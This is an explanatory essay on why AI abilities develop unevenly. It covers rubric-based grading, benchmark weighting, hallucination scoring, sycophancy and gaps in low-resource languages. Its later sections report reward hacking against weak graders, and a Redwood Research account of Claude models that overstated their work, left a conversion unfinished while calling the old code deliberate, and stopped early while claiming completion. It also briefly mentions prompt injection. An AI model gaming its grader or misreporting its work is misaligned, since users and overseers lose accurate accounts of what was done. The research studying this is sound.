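| Easy to check, large revenue | Writing code | Fast improvement, because developers can train on it and want to |
| Easy to check, little revenue | Using a small language correctly | A repair is possible but has to wait until it is cheap or somebody else pays |
| Hard to check, large revenue | Business strategy | Developers want a repair but have no good training score |
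| Hard to check, little revenue | Philosophy | Any improvement comes from transfer or imitation |

Business strategy is the most informative of these examples because developers have strong commercial reasons to make models better at it. If models remain weak there, lack of demand can't explain it.

A summary of Karpathy's April talk, which he had an AI model write, turns the argument into a rough formula:

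capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Because the factors multiply, a task that scores zero on any one of them gets no spike, however high it scores on the others. The formula is more useful as a checklist than for calculation, because nobody has measured the factors and they overlap. A developer's attention to a task depends largely on the task's economic value.

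The boundary between easy and hard to check also moves. A program can check the arithmetic in a business plan but not whether the plan will succeed. Karpathy thinks developers can make almost anything checkable to some extent, and for writing he suggests using a council of language models as judges. He attributes models' bloated code to training that rewards elegance poorly or not at all, and he sees no fundamental obstacle to a better reward. On his view, how long a weakness lasts depends on how soon someone builds a good grader.

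### Context, opponents, physical work and trust

Toner agrees that hard-to-check work will lag, but she also expects unevenness to last for reasons that have less to do with scoring.

One is the context a model needs. A code base is ideal for a language model because it is already text, but much of what Toner's colleague at Georgetown needs to know to manage research money is not. Toner adds that a model built for this job would probably be a one-off, and that developers would have to repeat the work elsewhere. This would make a fix harder to sell, in addition to being harder to build.

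An agent on the open web faces a different problem, because it will meet people who want it to fail. They can, for example, hide instructions in a web page for the agent to follow, which is called prompt injection. A developer can easily check whether such an attack worked, but the next attack may use a different method.

Physical work varies widely. In some areas of materials science, machines can already mix a compound, measure its density and try again. Toner's husband, a research chemist, builds a part, works out why it doesn't quite work, and builds another. A colleague with decades of experience could advise him over a video call, and many definitions would count that advice as purely cognitive work. Toner doubts that a model without hands-on experience could give such advice well. A reader replied that teaching an electronics lab course over Zoom during the pandemic had been nearly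 impossible, although it was nominally a cognitive task.

Toner's last reason concerns relationships. Models can already build rapport with one person by text, but she expects a considerable delay before they can manage a video call full of people with conflicting interests, or earn a supplier's trust over several years. Such trust is also a poor training signal, because it takes a long time to develop and depends on much besides the model's behaviour.

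Toner's claim, which she introduces with a "maybe", is about the order in which AI gains abilities and the time between them. She does not call any of this work impossible for AI, and thinks models are probably improving at much of it. She also considers lasting unevenness compatible with severe disruption in the short run and with AI surpassing people at most or all tasks in the long run.

### The cost of mistakes

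Another difference between tasks is whether the AI only produces text, as a research tool does, or spends money, as a shopping agent does. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra published in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said he had found AI research tools more useful than shopping agents.

An error rate that is acceptable in one product can be ruinous in another. Suppose an AI research tool and an AI flight-booking agent both make a serious mistake 5% of the time. A bad research report might waste ten minutes. A wrong flight that the airline won't refund might cost $400. That averages $20 per booking, which could easily exceed what the customer would pay for the convenience.

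Models also get less practice at tasks where mistakes are expensive. A model can break a copy of a program a thousand times, but no travel company would let an agent book a thousand wrong flights to learn. Simulated websites avoid the expense, though they may leave out what makes real ones difficult. Narayanan expects much of the learning to happen inside real organisations, where people are reluctant to be experimented on, and he thinks this limits how fast AI can develop.

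Ajeya Cotra, who then advised the funder Open Philanthropy on advanced AI, replied that reliability might depend on one or two general abilities, such as noticing one's own mistakes and learning from few examples. If models reached human level in those, many gaps could close at once. She imagined that 10 million rounds of video game practice might cut the real examples needed to train an AI lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. Narayanan agreed that such transfer would count against his view, as would a dependable general assistant for email and travel within a year or two.

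Coding agents have since become much more reliable. Karpathy says that by December 2025 he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected one. This is one user's impression of work in which tests catch many errors and a programmer can undo most of the rest. It supports Cotra's optimism about the pace of improvement but does not show that agents can be trusted with purchases.

### Turning expert judgement into a score

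The case that weaknesses last would be much less convincing if developers could build good graders for medical advice or business plans. The main method so far is to have a language model score answers against a rubric, as vendors do for slide decks.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this at the data company Scale AI. A language model wrote a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, guided by a reference answer. In one version, each criterion had a weight, such as 1.0 if it was essential, 0.7 if important and 0.3 if optional, and the score was:

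score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Suppose a question about a sudden, severe headache has two essential criteria, one important one and one optional one, with a total weight of 3.0. An answer that misses only one essential criterion scores 2.0 ÷ 3.0, or 0.67. In the version that worked best overall, the grader read the whole rubric and then gave a single mark from 1 to 10.

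The researchers used these scores to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. One comparison used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They trained on about 3,500 of its prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | Score on HealthBench (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| RL with an overall mark and no rubric | 23.9 |
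| RL with an overall mark and a reference answer | 31.7 |
| RL with an AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| RL with a rubric written by people | 34.8 |
| RL with an AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

Adding the best rubric raised the score by half compared with using an overall mark alone, so RL can improve work that has no single correct answer. AI-written rubrics did as well as human ones when a reference answer was available, which keeps costs down. But rubrics written without a reference answer were barely more useful than giving the grader the reference answer alone. Someone therefore still has to know what a good answer looks like, which is much harder for a five-year business strategy than for a common medical question.

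GPT-4o-mini also graded the final tests, so some of the gain could come from the model learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. In a separate test on multiple-choice science questions with known answers, training with rubrics beat training on marks given without a rubric by up to 7% in relative terms. That makes it less likely that the whole gain came from this effect, but the improvement is much smaller than the best result in medicine.

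Expert comparisons offer another way to check a grader. Gunjal and colleagues took answers that practitioners had approved, altered a copy of each, and measured how often various models scored the approved answer higher. Rubrics made judges of every size more accurate, and smaller ones gained most. But telling a good answer from an altered version of it is probably easier than choosing between two plausible pieces of advice. Developers can also train a reward model directly on comparisons, though Gunjal and colleagues note that such graders need many comparisons and tend to pick up superficial preferences, such as favoring longer answers.

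Rubrics can add information even where an automatic check exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of rubric methods, describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty steps even when the final answer would pass an automatic check.

### Training against a weak grader

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) examines what a model learns when its grader makes mistakes. The team, another group at Scale AI that included some of the same researchers, trained a version of the same small model on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. They ran each experiment once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model.

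Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, formed a reference panel that did not influence the training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of the criteria in each subject.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and calculated what share of that credit all three panel members rejected. If the model gained credit for 100 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejected 40, the rate would be 40%.

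| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training, then, the model with the weak grader was mostly learning to earn credit it did not deserve. Its training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The one trained with the stronger grader was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak grader in medicine in much the same way.

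The researchers sorted 53,447 of the undeserved credits by type. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming a drug but not its maximum dose when both were required. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer hadn't stated. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better grader seems to reduce all three types by a similar factor.

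Models can also learn to claim that their own answers are correct or meet the rubric, and *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a grader could give such answers high scores. In one trained model, all eight answers to the same prompt received full marks in 41% of cases. The rubric provides no signal for further training in those cases because the scores are identical.

#### Detecting the problem and reducing it

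*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + random error

The score might be biased toward long answers, flattery or self-praise. Training increases the score, and if these traits are easier to increase than quality, the score can rise while quality stays flat or falls. Developers can't observe true quality directly, so they need some other way to notice when this happens.

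One way to detect a model exploiting its grader is to have a second, stronger model grade the same answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains why this works even if the second model has its own bias. A grader that always gives 5 points too many raises all its scores by the same amount, which cannot make one grader's scores rise during training while the other's fall. If the scores do diverge this way, the model is probably exploiting the first grader.

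Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second grader. They have the trained model write answers with the rubric, then calculate how much less likely it would have been to write them without it. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four experiments, the measure closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the score's own peak. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

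Other remedies aim to make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the model cannot adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training.

### What a rubric leaves out

A perfect grader would still reward the wrong thing if the rubric omitted something important. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, strong judges preferred the model trained with the better grader when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model when they compared answers without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

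A likely reason is that most criteria reward the presence of a particular point. Longer answers cover more points, but they are also more likely to contain errors. The evidence for this is only correlational, and the judges without rubrics were also language models with their own preferences. Even so, the result suggests that a developer who improves only the grader will eventually be limited by the rubric.

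The experiment also favoured the developer in one respect, because the better grader was far larger than the model it graded. A company training its most capable model has no stronger model to grade it, so it has to rely on checking work being easier than doing it. This is true of a proof or a program with good tests, but less clearly true of a plan for entering a new market.

### How a visible weakness becomes a hidden one

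Training against an imperfect grader can make a model's failures harder for customers to notice. Suppose a model writes 100 market reports, of which 40 are obviously unfinished. After training against a grader that rewards the appearance of thoroughness, 30 are bad, but only 5 of those look bad. Complaints fall from 40 to 5, although the number of bad reports has fallen by only a quarter, and customers now mistake 25 bad reports for good ones. The developer therefore has less commercial reason to find a better fix.

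*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that something like this has happened in commercial models. It draws mostly on one researcher's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The researcher found that the models often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mainly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard to check with a program.

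In one case, the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling several jobs at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. Existing tests passed because nothing they covered had changed. In its report, the model described the old code as kept deliberately for compatibility. When the researcher asked whether it had made the conversion, the model said it had not.

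As in that reply, the models usually disclosed a gap when asked directly but did not mention it unprompted. Users who know what to ask can therefore work around this weakness more easily than they could outright lying.

The researcher found that having a second AI model review the work on the user's behalf helped, but these reviewers sometimes accepted the first model's account of its own work. They were also more likely to miss cheating if their instructions did not mention it. Reviews became less reliable when the system doing the work had been using similar reviews to guide itself. The researcher estimates that, with tailored instructions and reviewers, one aspect of the problem was about 80% resolved and another about 50%.

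The essay attributes the behaviour mainly to poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during RL. A grader that penalises visible failures but misses omissions would reward a model for skipping the difficult part and not mentioning it. The Scale AI experiments show that grader errors can produce this kind of effect, though in small models with short answers. Redwood Research observed the behaviour in commercial models but had no access to their training. Together, these findings make the explanation plausible, but to test it directly, a developer would have to change the grading and see whether the behaviour goes away.

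There are other reasons to be cautious about the essay, most of which it acknowledges. The researcher used the models in unusual ways, often leaving them to work alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities. Someone closely supervising a model on ordinary programming tasks would probably see fewer problems. Some of the failures may have come from simple mistakes or lack of skill rather than a learned habit of looking successful. The essay has no control group or systematic count of failures, and later Claude models may behave differently.

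For the same kind of work, the researcher gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. Companies have a strong incentive to fix failures that customers notice. But the researcher thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer may be nearly as hard as producing it.

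## Whether benchmarks and buyers expose a weakness

Customers can reward a developer for fixing a weakness only if somebody notices it. They may miss it because the model overstates the quality of its work, as Redwood Research described. A weakness can also go unnoticed when every published figure is accurate. Organisations increasingly choose AI systems by their public benchmark scores, and each score averages over tasks that may have little in common with the buyer's work.

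### How an average hides a long gap

In the bridge that Gans uses to represent a model's knowledge, spans of 2 and 8 metres average 5 metres, but a person crossing it experiences an average of 6.8. The full model also specifies how unreliable an answer is at each point. For any task between two pylons, the AI model estimates an answer from the known answers at either end, and its expected squared error is:

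error = (distance to one pylon × distance to the other) ÷ length of the span

The error is zero at a pylon and largest in the middle of a span, where it reaches 1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 on the short spans and 4 × 4 ÷ 8 = 2 on the long ones. The average error over a span is one sixth of the span's length, so a span four times as long has four times the average error.

When the pylons stand at random points, with an average of λ per metre, the average gap between them is 1/λ metres, and the gap around a user's task averages 2/λ metres. Doubling λ halves both averages and the user's average error, but the gap around the task is still twice the average gap.

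The size of this difference depends on how uneven the gaps are:

gap a user experiences = average gap × (1 + CV²)

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. On the bridge it is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, which gives 5 × 1.36 = 6.8 metres. It is 1 for randomly placed pylons and 0 for evenly spaced ones. Spacing random pylons evenly would therefore help users as much as doubling the number of pylons. A developer can approximate even spacing by collecting data on subjects where the model is weak, or by giving those subjects more weight in training.

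A benchmark with one question per gap gives the developer no reason to do so. Suppose the developer can afford one more pylon on a 10-metre stretch of the bridge:

| New pylon | Spans (metres) | Average span | Average a user experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 8 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Middle of the short span | 1, 1, 8 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Middle of the long span | 2, 4, 4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

Both choices improve the benchmark figure equally, but users gain 16 times as much from splitting the long span. If the short span takes even slightly fewer resources to work on, a developer who cares only about the benchmark will choose the short span.

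Gans also finds that as a model's overall coverage improves, closing the remaining gaps becomes more valuable relative to adding coverage everywhere. This supports the view that fixing specific weaknesses becomes more worthwhile as models get stronger, provided that someone measures what users experience.

### When a firm's work differs from the benchmark

This version of the model, from January 2026, assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly over everything a person might ask. Under that assumption, users encounter more error than the benchmark shows unless the pylons are evenly spaced. But developers try to collect data on popular subjects, so the pylons may be closest together around the most common tasks, and a benchmark could then show more error than users encounter.

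Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a retitled version that the National Bureau of Economic Research distributes, gives each organisation its own mix of tasks. Its conclusion is conditional: a system does worse at work than on the benchmark exactly when the organisation relies most on the tasks that the system handles worst. Subtracting one weighted average from the other expresses this as a formula:

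error at work − error on the benchmark = sum over all tasks of (use weight − benchmark weight) × error

The use weight is a task's share of the organisation's work, and the benchmark weight is its share of the benchmark score. In the bridge example, the benchmark gives each kind of span a weight of 0.5, while the user's weights are 0.2 and 0.8. If the span lengths stand for the errors, the benchmark's weighted average is 5 metres and the user's is 6.8. Multiplying each difference in weight by the span length gives the same gap, (−0.3 × 2) + (0.3 × 8) = 1.8 metres.

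Suppose a model makes errors on 2%, 2%, 2% and 30% of attempts at four kinds of task. A benchmark that weights them equally reports an average error rate of 9%. A firm with 70% of its work in the fourth task and 10% in each of the others has an error rate of 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 2% = 21.6%. Another firm, with 2% of its work in the fourth task, has an error rate of about 2.6%. The benchmark understates the first firm's error rate and overstates the second's.

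### Who would pay for the repair

If a developer cut the error rate on the fourth task from 30% to 10%, the benchmark average would fall from 9% to 4%. The first firm's error rate would fall from 21.6% to 7.6%, while the second firm's would barely change. Suppose each firm gives the model 100,000 tasks a year and spends $5 correcting each error. The improvement would save the first firm $70,000 a year and the second $2,000.

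If a large repair costs $4.7 million, as estimated earlier, the developer would need 68 customers like the first firm, or 2,350 like the second, each paying its full savings for a year, to cover the cost. A weakness can therefore cost one customer a lot of money and still not be worth repairing unless many others do similar work.

The first firm also has to know what the repair is worth to it. If it judged by the benchmark, it would expect the repair to prevent five errors per 100 tasks instead of 14, and value it at $25,000 rather than $70,000. Gans argues that better information about a firm's own work would direct investment towards targeted fixes whose value a public benchmark does not show.

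He recommends that providers publish performance by task category. The firm could then multiply each category's error rate by that category's share of its work and calculate 21.6% without testing the model. Developers could also see which category to improve to win a particular customer. The categories would have to be narrow, because a single figure for "office work" would hide the 30% in an average again. A provider whose model does badly in a category also has a reason not to publish that result, so independent evaluators may have to.

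Users who know about a weakness don't always demand a fix. In Gans's model, users who can tell when an answer is unreliable will use the AI on its good tasks and do the rest another way. This makes the AI useful to people who would otherwise reject it, but lowers the value of fixing the weakness. Gans adds that users may not notice improvements in areas they have learned to avoid. A developer might fix a weakness and see little extra revenue until customers try the task again.

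### What buyers and public tests can find

A company can run its own test instead of relying on someone else's average score. Fortune (2025) recommends starting with material the system will encounter, such as customers' questions and internal documents, and writing artificial cases when real ones are scarce or confidential. Salesforce did this on a larger scale by building an internal benchmark for its customer-management software.

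Even a small test of this kind reveals a common weakness. The firm with 70% of its work in the weak category would expect about 11 errors in 50 of its own tasks, more than twice as many as it would expect from the published average. A test of that size would probably miss a rarer fault. If a model makes a disastrous mistake once in every 100 tasks on average, a test of 50 tasks has a 61% chance of containing none. Recognising wrong answers can also be expensive in law or medicine.

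Buyers without their own tests depend on public benchmarks, which leave out much of what people do at work. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, which summarizes a comparison of agent benchmarks with human jobs, reports that the benchmarks together covered 56.5% of work activities. The broadest, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, GDPval, covered 47.8%. Together, the benchmarks covered 85.4% of the 41 skill categories. A model's score may therefore reflect the general skill a buyer needs but not how well the model applies it to a particular job.

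Academic research is also uneven. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) sorted 15,934 papers on language models, published at four major conferences between 2023 and 2025, by which of 14 broad abilities they studied. They drew these abilities from research on human thinking.

| Ability | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Understanding meaning in language | 22.3% |
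| Reasoning | 21.3% |
| Planning and decision-making | 13.5% |
| Perception | 12.3% |

Six of the 14 abilities each appeared in fewer than 2% of the papers. Even within ten of the 14 abilities, at least 90% of the papers on that ability covered the same subskill. Only 62 papers studied both understanding of other minds and social interaction, although the two are closely related.

These figures count academic papers, not AI companies' private tests or training budgets. An ability that few people study also isn't necessarily weak. Still, the figures suggest that an outsider could discover a decline in reasoning much more easily than a decline in one of the neglected abilities.

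### How scoring can reward a fault

A test can cover the right subject and still reward a weakness. The best-documented example is hallucination, in which a model states something false but plausible with apparent confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

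"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains hallucinations in two stages, beginning with pretraining. Many facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead.

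Kalai and colleagues argue that this lesson doesn't last because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. The researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, compare models to students who fill in every blank on an exam.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One declines to answer the remaining 40, while the other guesses, getting 10 right and 30 wrong. Ordinary scoring counts only correct answers, so the guessing model wins 70 to 60, even though the first model made no errors. A developer that picked the higher-scoring version would release the one that makes up answers.

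The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a test sets a confidence threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that has a chance *p* of being right can expect this score from answering:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The result is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering raises the expected score only above the threshold. The penalty for an error is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%.

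| Penalty per error | Careful model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 (threshold 50%) | 60 | 40 |
| 3 (threshold 75%) | 60 | −20 |

Santosh Vempala, a co-author of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, said in a talk on the paper that the confidence threshold for answering could change with the context. A doctor might want a higher threshold than someone looking for ideas. The test has to specify the threshold, because without it even perfect confidence estimates would not determine when the model should guess.

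Researchers had already built benchmarks for hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a few of these cannot outweigh the many prominent tests that reward guessing. They want the prominent tests to be scored differently. OpenAI's post accompanying the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says that most evaluations encourage guessing, but that these evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

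#### What has changed since 2025

At least one prominent evaluator, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, penalizes wrong answers. Its knowledge test AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing when a model declines, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

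Hallucination rates differ greatly between models. Live in the Future, a website that reproduces some of the AA-Omniscience results, lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so it must have answered about 37% wrongly and declined only 6%. A model with the same accuracy but a hallucination rate of 36% would have answered only about 15% wrongly. Ordinary scoring would rank the two equally, while AA-Omniscience would give GPT-5.5 about 20 points and the other model about 42.

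These second-hand figures cover models that predate GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how the newest models behave. But the wide range among models of similar strength suggests that frequent guessing results at least partly from how developers train a model. GPT-5.5 also scored highest of the three on Artificial Analysis's overall index, at 60 against 57 for both others. A buyer who looked only at the index would not have known that GPT-5.5 was the most likely to answer when it should have declined.

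*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the May 2026 Nature version of a paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, reports that the most advanced models still hallucinate, despite remedies such as searching for sources and checking several answers for consistency.

Their argument shows that ordinary scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of the problem this causes. To measure that, a developer would have to train two models in the same way, except for selecting versions of one by accuracy and versions of the other by a score that penalizes wrong answers. Customers may also contribute, since someone who wants a quick answer may prefer a model that always gives one, at least until a wrong answer causes them trouble.

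### When developers aim at the benchmark

How a benchmark weights its questions can also influence which skills developers improve. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission write in their review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, that benchmarks currently shape the direction of AI development. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically, treating a benchmark much like a bonus scheme for employees. The benchmark's designer decides how much each question counts, and the developer puts its effort where each dollar raises the total score most.

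In the simplest case, where work on one skill has no effect on another, the result is:

improvement in a skill = weight in the score × improvability

A skill has high improvability when inexpensive training improves it a lot. If two skills have the same weight but improvabilities of 4 and 1, the first will improve four times as much, so an evenly weighted benchmark can lead to an uneven model. A skill with no weight improves only if work on other skills transfers to it.

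This does not mean that a designer should give the most weight to whatever is weakest. In a benchmark with a single item, the best weight is:

weight = social value × improvability ÷ (improvability + risk aversion × noise)

Noise is the variation in scores between training runs that should have given the same result. It matters because a risk-averse developer needs a larger reward before it will pay for training that may not raise its score. Suppose an item has a social value of 10, and risk aversion × noise equals 1. The best weight is 8 if the item's improvability is 4, but only 5 if its improvability is 1. Under this model, it is therefore best to give some weaknesses that are valuable but hard to fix less attention than their value alone would justify.

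Haupt and colleagues also examined OLMES, a widely used set of questions on science, mathematics, common sense and other subjects. They compared it with what 1,500 workers said they wanted AI to take over or help with. Few questions, especially in mathematics, related to the activities workers most wanted AI to improve. Imitating sample answers was the cheapest way to improve performance on about half the questions, while more pretraining was the cheapest for only 14%. Weighting all questions equally would therefore encourage developers to work on whatever imitation fixes easily.

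These results come from small models, with at most 4 billion parameters, so the costs may be very different for leading models. Workers' wishes also differ from commercial demand. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out consumers, companies and safety, among other interests. A benchmark could therefore score well on it without testing what customers pay for.

#### Choosing the best of many attempts

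A developer can also raise its score without fixing a weakness. Until 2025, one of the most influential rankings was Chatbot Arena, where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

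Reporting only the best score can by itself produce an apparent improvement. If all 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points above their true level on average. Private versions usually differ in quality, so part of any advantage may be real, but a buyer who sees only the winning score can't tell how much.

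Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open models together had received under a third. In their experiments, training on such data could more than double a model's win rate on a test resembling the Arena. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study. Even so, a company that knows what the site's visitors ask and like can train its model to suit them, and the resulting gain may not help customers who use the model for different work.

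#### When the test itself is faulty

Old benchmarks can make a weakness look larger or smaller than it is. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, was long a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems.

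A developer that assumed every failure showed a real weakness could have spent money fixing one that didn't exist. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the benchmark, enough to hide or exaggerate most differences between leading models. OpenAI's audit concentrated on problems that models failed, so the share of faulty tests among the other 362 may be much lower. A model that has memorized a solution can also pass without being able to solve a similar problem in a customer's code. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of programming ability.

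### A fault that users reward

Better tests help most when customers would object to the weaknesses they reveal. Customers are less certain to object to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them whether or not they are right. A user may not recognise flattering advice as flattery, and may like the model more because of it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured both sycophancy in AI models and people's reaction to it. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

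Participants who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated those answers as better, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again. A developer that judged its models by ratings or repeat use would therefore have mistaken the fault for an improvement. The experiments measured attitudes and intentions soon after a conversation, so they don't show whether people would still prefer such a model after months of bad advice.

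OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened other signals that limited sycophancy. People in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway.

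Public ridicule exposed the problem quickly because the flattery was extreme. A model that agrees with its user a little too often would attract far fewer complaints. Business customers may be less tolerant than individuals, since an employer who pays for reviews of contracts or code loses money when the model approves bad work. But an employer who chooses a system by asking staff which one they prefer may also select the more sycophantic model.

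Anthropic's automated researchers reduced ten behaviours in small models, including telling users what they want to hear, so the cost of fixing this weakness is probably not the main obstacle. A developer that makes the same fix in a commercial product may have to accept lower user ratings, at least at first, and needs a separate measure of whether the advice is good.

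## Weaknesses with few paying customers: small languages and philosophical reasoning

Users may reward flattery, but hardly anyone wants a model that misunderstands Yoruba or reasons badly about ethics. Developers still have little commercial reason to fix either weakness, because few customers pay for Yoruba and probably even fewer for philosophy. Researchers can measure the language gap by giving a model the same exam in English and in Yoruba. A gap in philosophical reasoning is harder to find and close because philosophers often disagree about what a good answer is.

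### The gap between English and other languages

Researchers call a language low-resource when models have little digital text in it to learn from. Such a language can still have many speakers, as Yoruba does, with tens of millions, mostly in Nigeria. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a large gap in AI models' ability and safety between a few globally dominant languages and many others.

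A common way to measure the gap in ability is to translate MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, such as law and medicine. Anthropic's *Multilingual Support*, a guidance page for software developers, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 90.1% of the questions correctly in English and 58.5% in Yoruba, so its Yoruba score was 64.9% of its English score. Anthropic published its 2025 figures as percentages of the English score, and the latest version of the page covers its 2026 models. The table follows Sonnet, the company's mid-priced line.

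| Language | Sonnet 3.5 (2024) | Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Sonnet 5.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 96.9% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Hindi | 89.3% | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| Bengali | 85.9% | 95.4% | 97.2% |
| Swahili | 83.9% | 91.1% | 96.9% |
| Yoruba | 64.9% | 79.7% | 93.6% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the two later models used a mode that allows longer reasoning and the 2026 scores come from a different version of the exam, which covers 42 languages. Percentages of this kind also overstate a weak model's ability, because guessing among four options earns 25%. With 25 points subtracted from both scores, Sonnet 3.5's result in Yoruba was only about 51% of its result in English. These problems affect the size of the improvement but are unlikely to explain all of it.

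Cheap models took longer to improve. In Yoruba, Haiku, Anthropic's least expensive line, reached 46.1% of its English score in 2024, only 52.7% in 2025, and 87.0% in 2026. Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the latest table, reached 98.5%. A business whose customers have little money is likely to choose the cheap model, so many Yoruba speakers may encounter a much larger gap between English and Yoruba than the best score suggests.

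#### Harder tests

The gap between high-resource and low-resource languages is wider in translation than on multiple-choice exams, which require a model to read a language but not to write it. In *M-GATE* (2026), the average translation score for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 across successive model releases, while that for high-resource languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because the high scores had little room to rise. The best recent models reached about 0.74 on low-resource languages, still clearly below the high-resource average.

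*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested models by having them translate text out of its original language and back, then scoring the result for errors. Leading open models scored above 88 on languages with plenty of text and below 50 on low-resource ones, a level the paper calls unusable. Results on two common multilingual benchmarks had a slightly negative correlation with users' ratings, though the correlations are imprecise because the paper compared only six models, each with and without extended reasoning. But a developer that relied on those benchmarks could easily believe it had fixed its model's weakness in a language when users still found the output poor.

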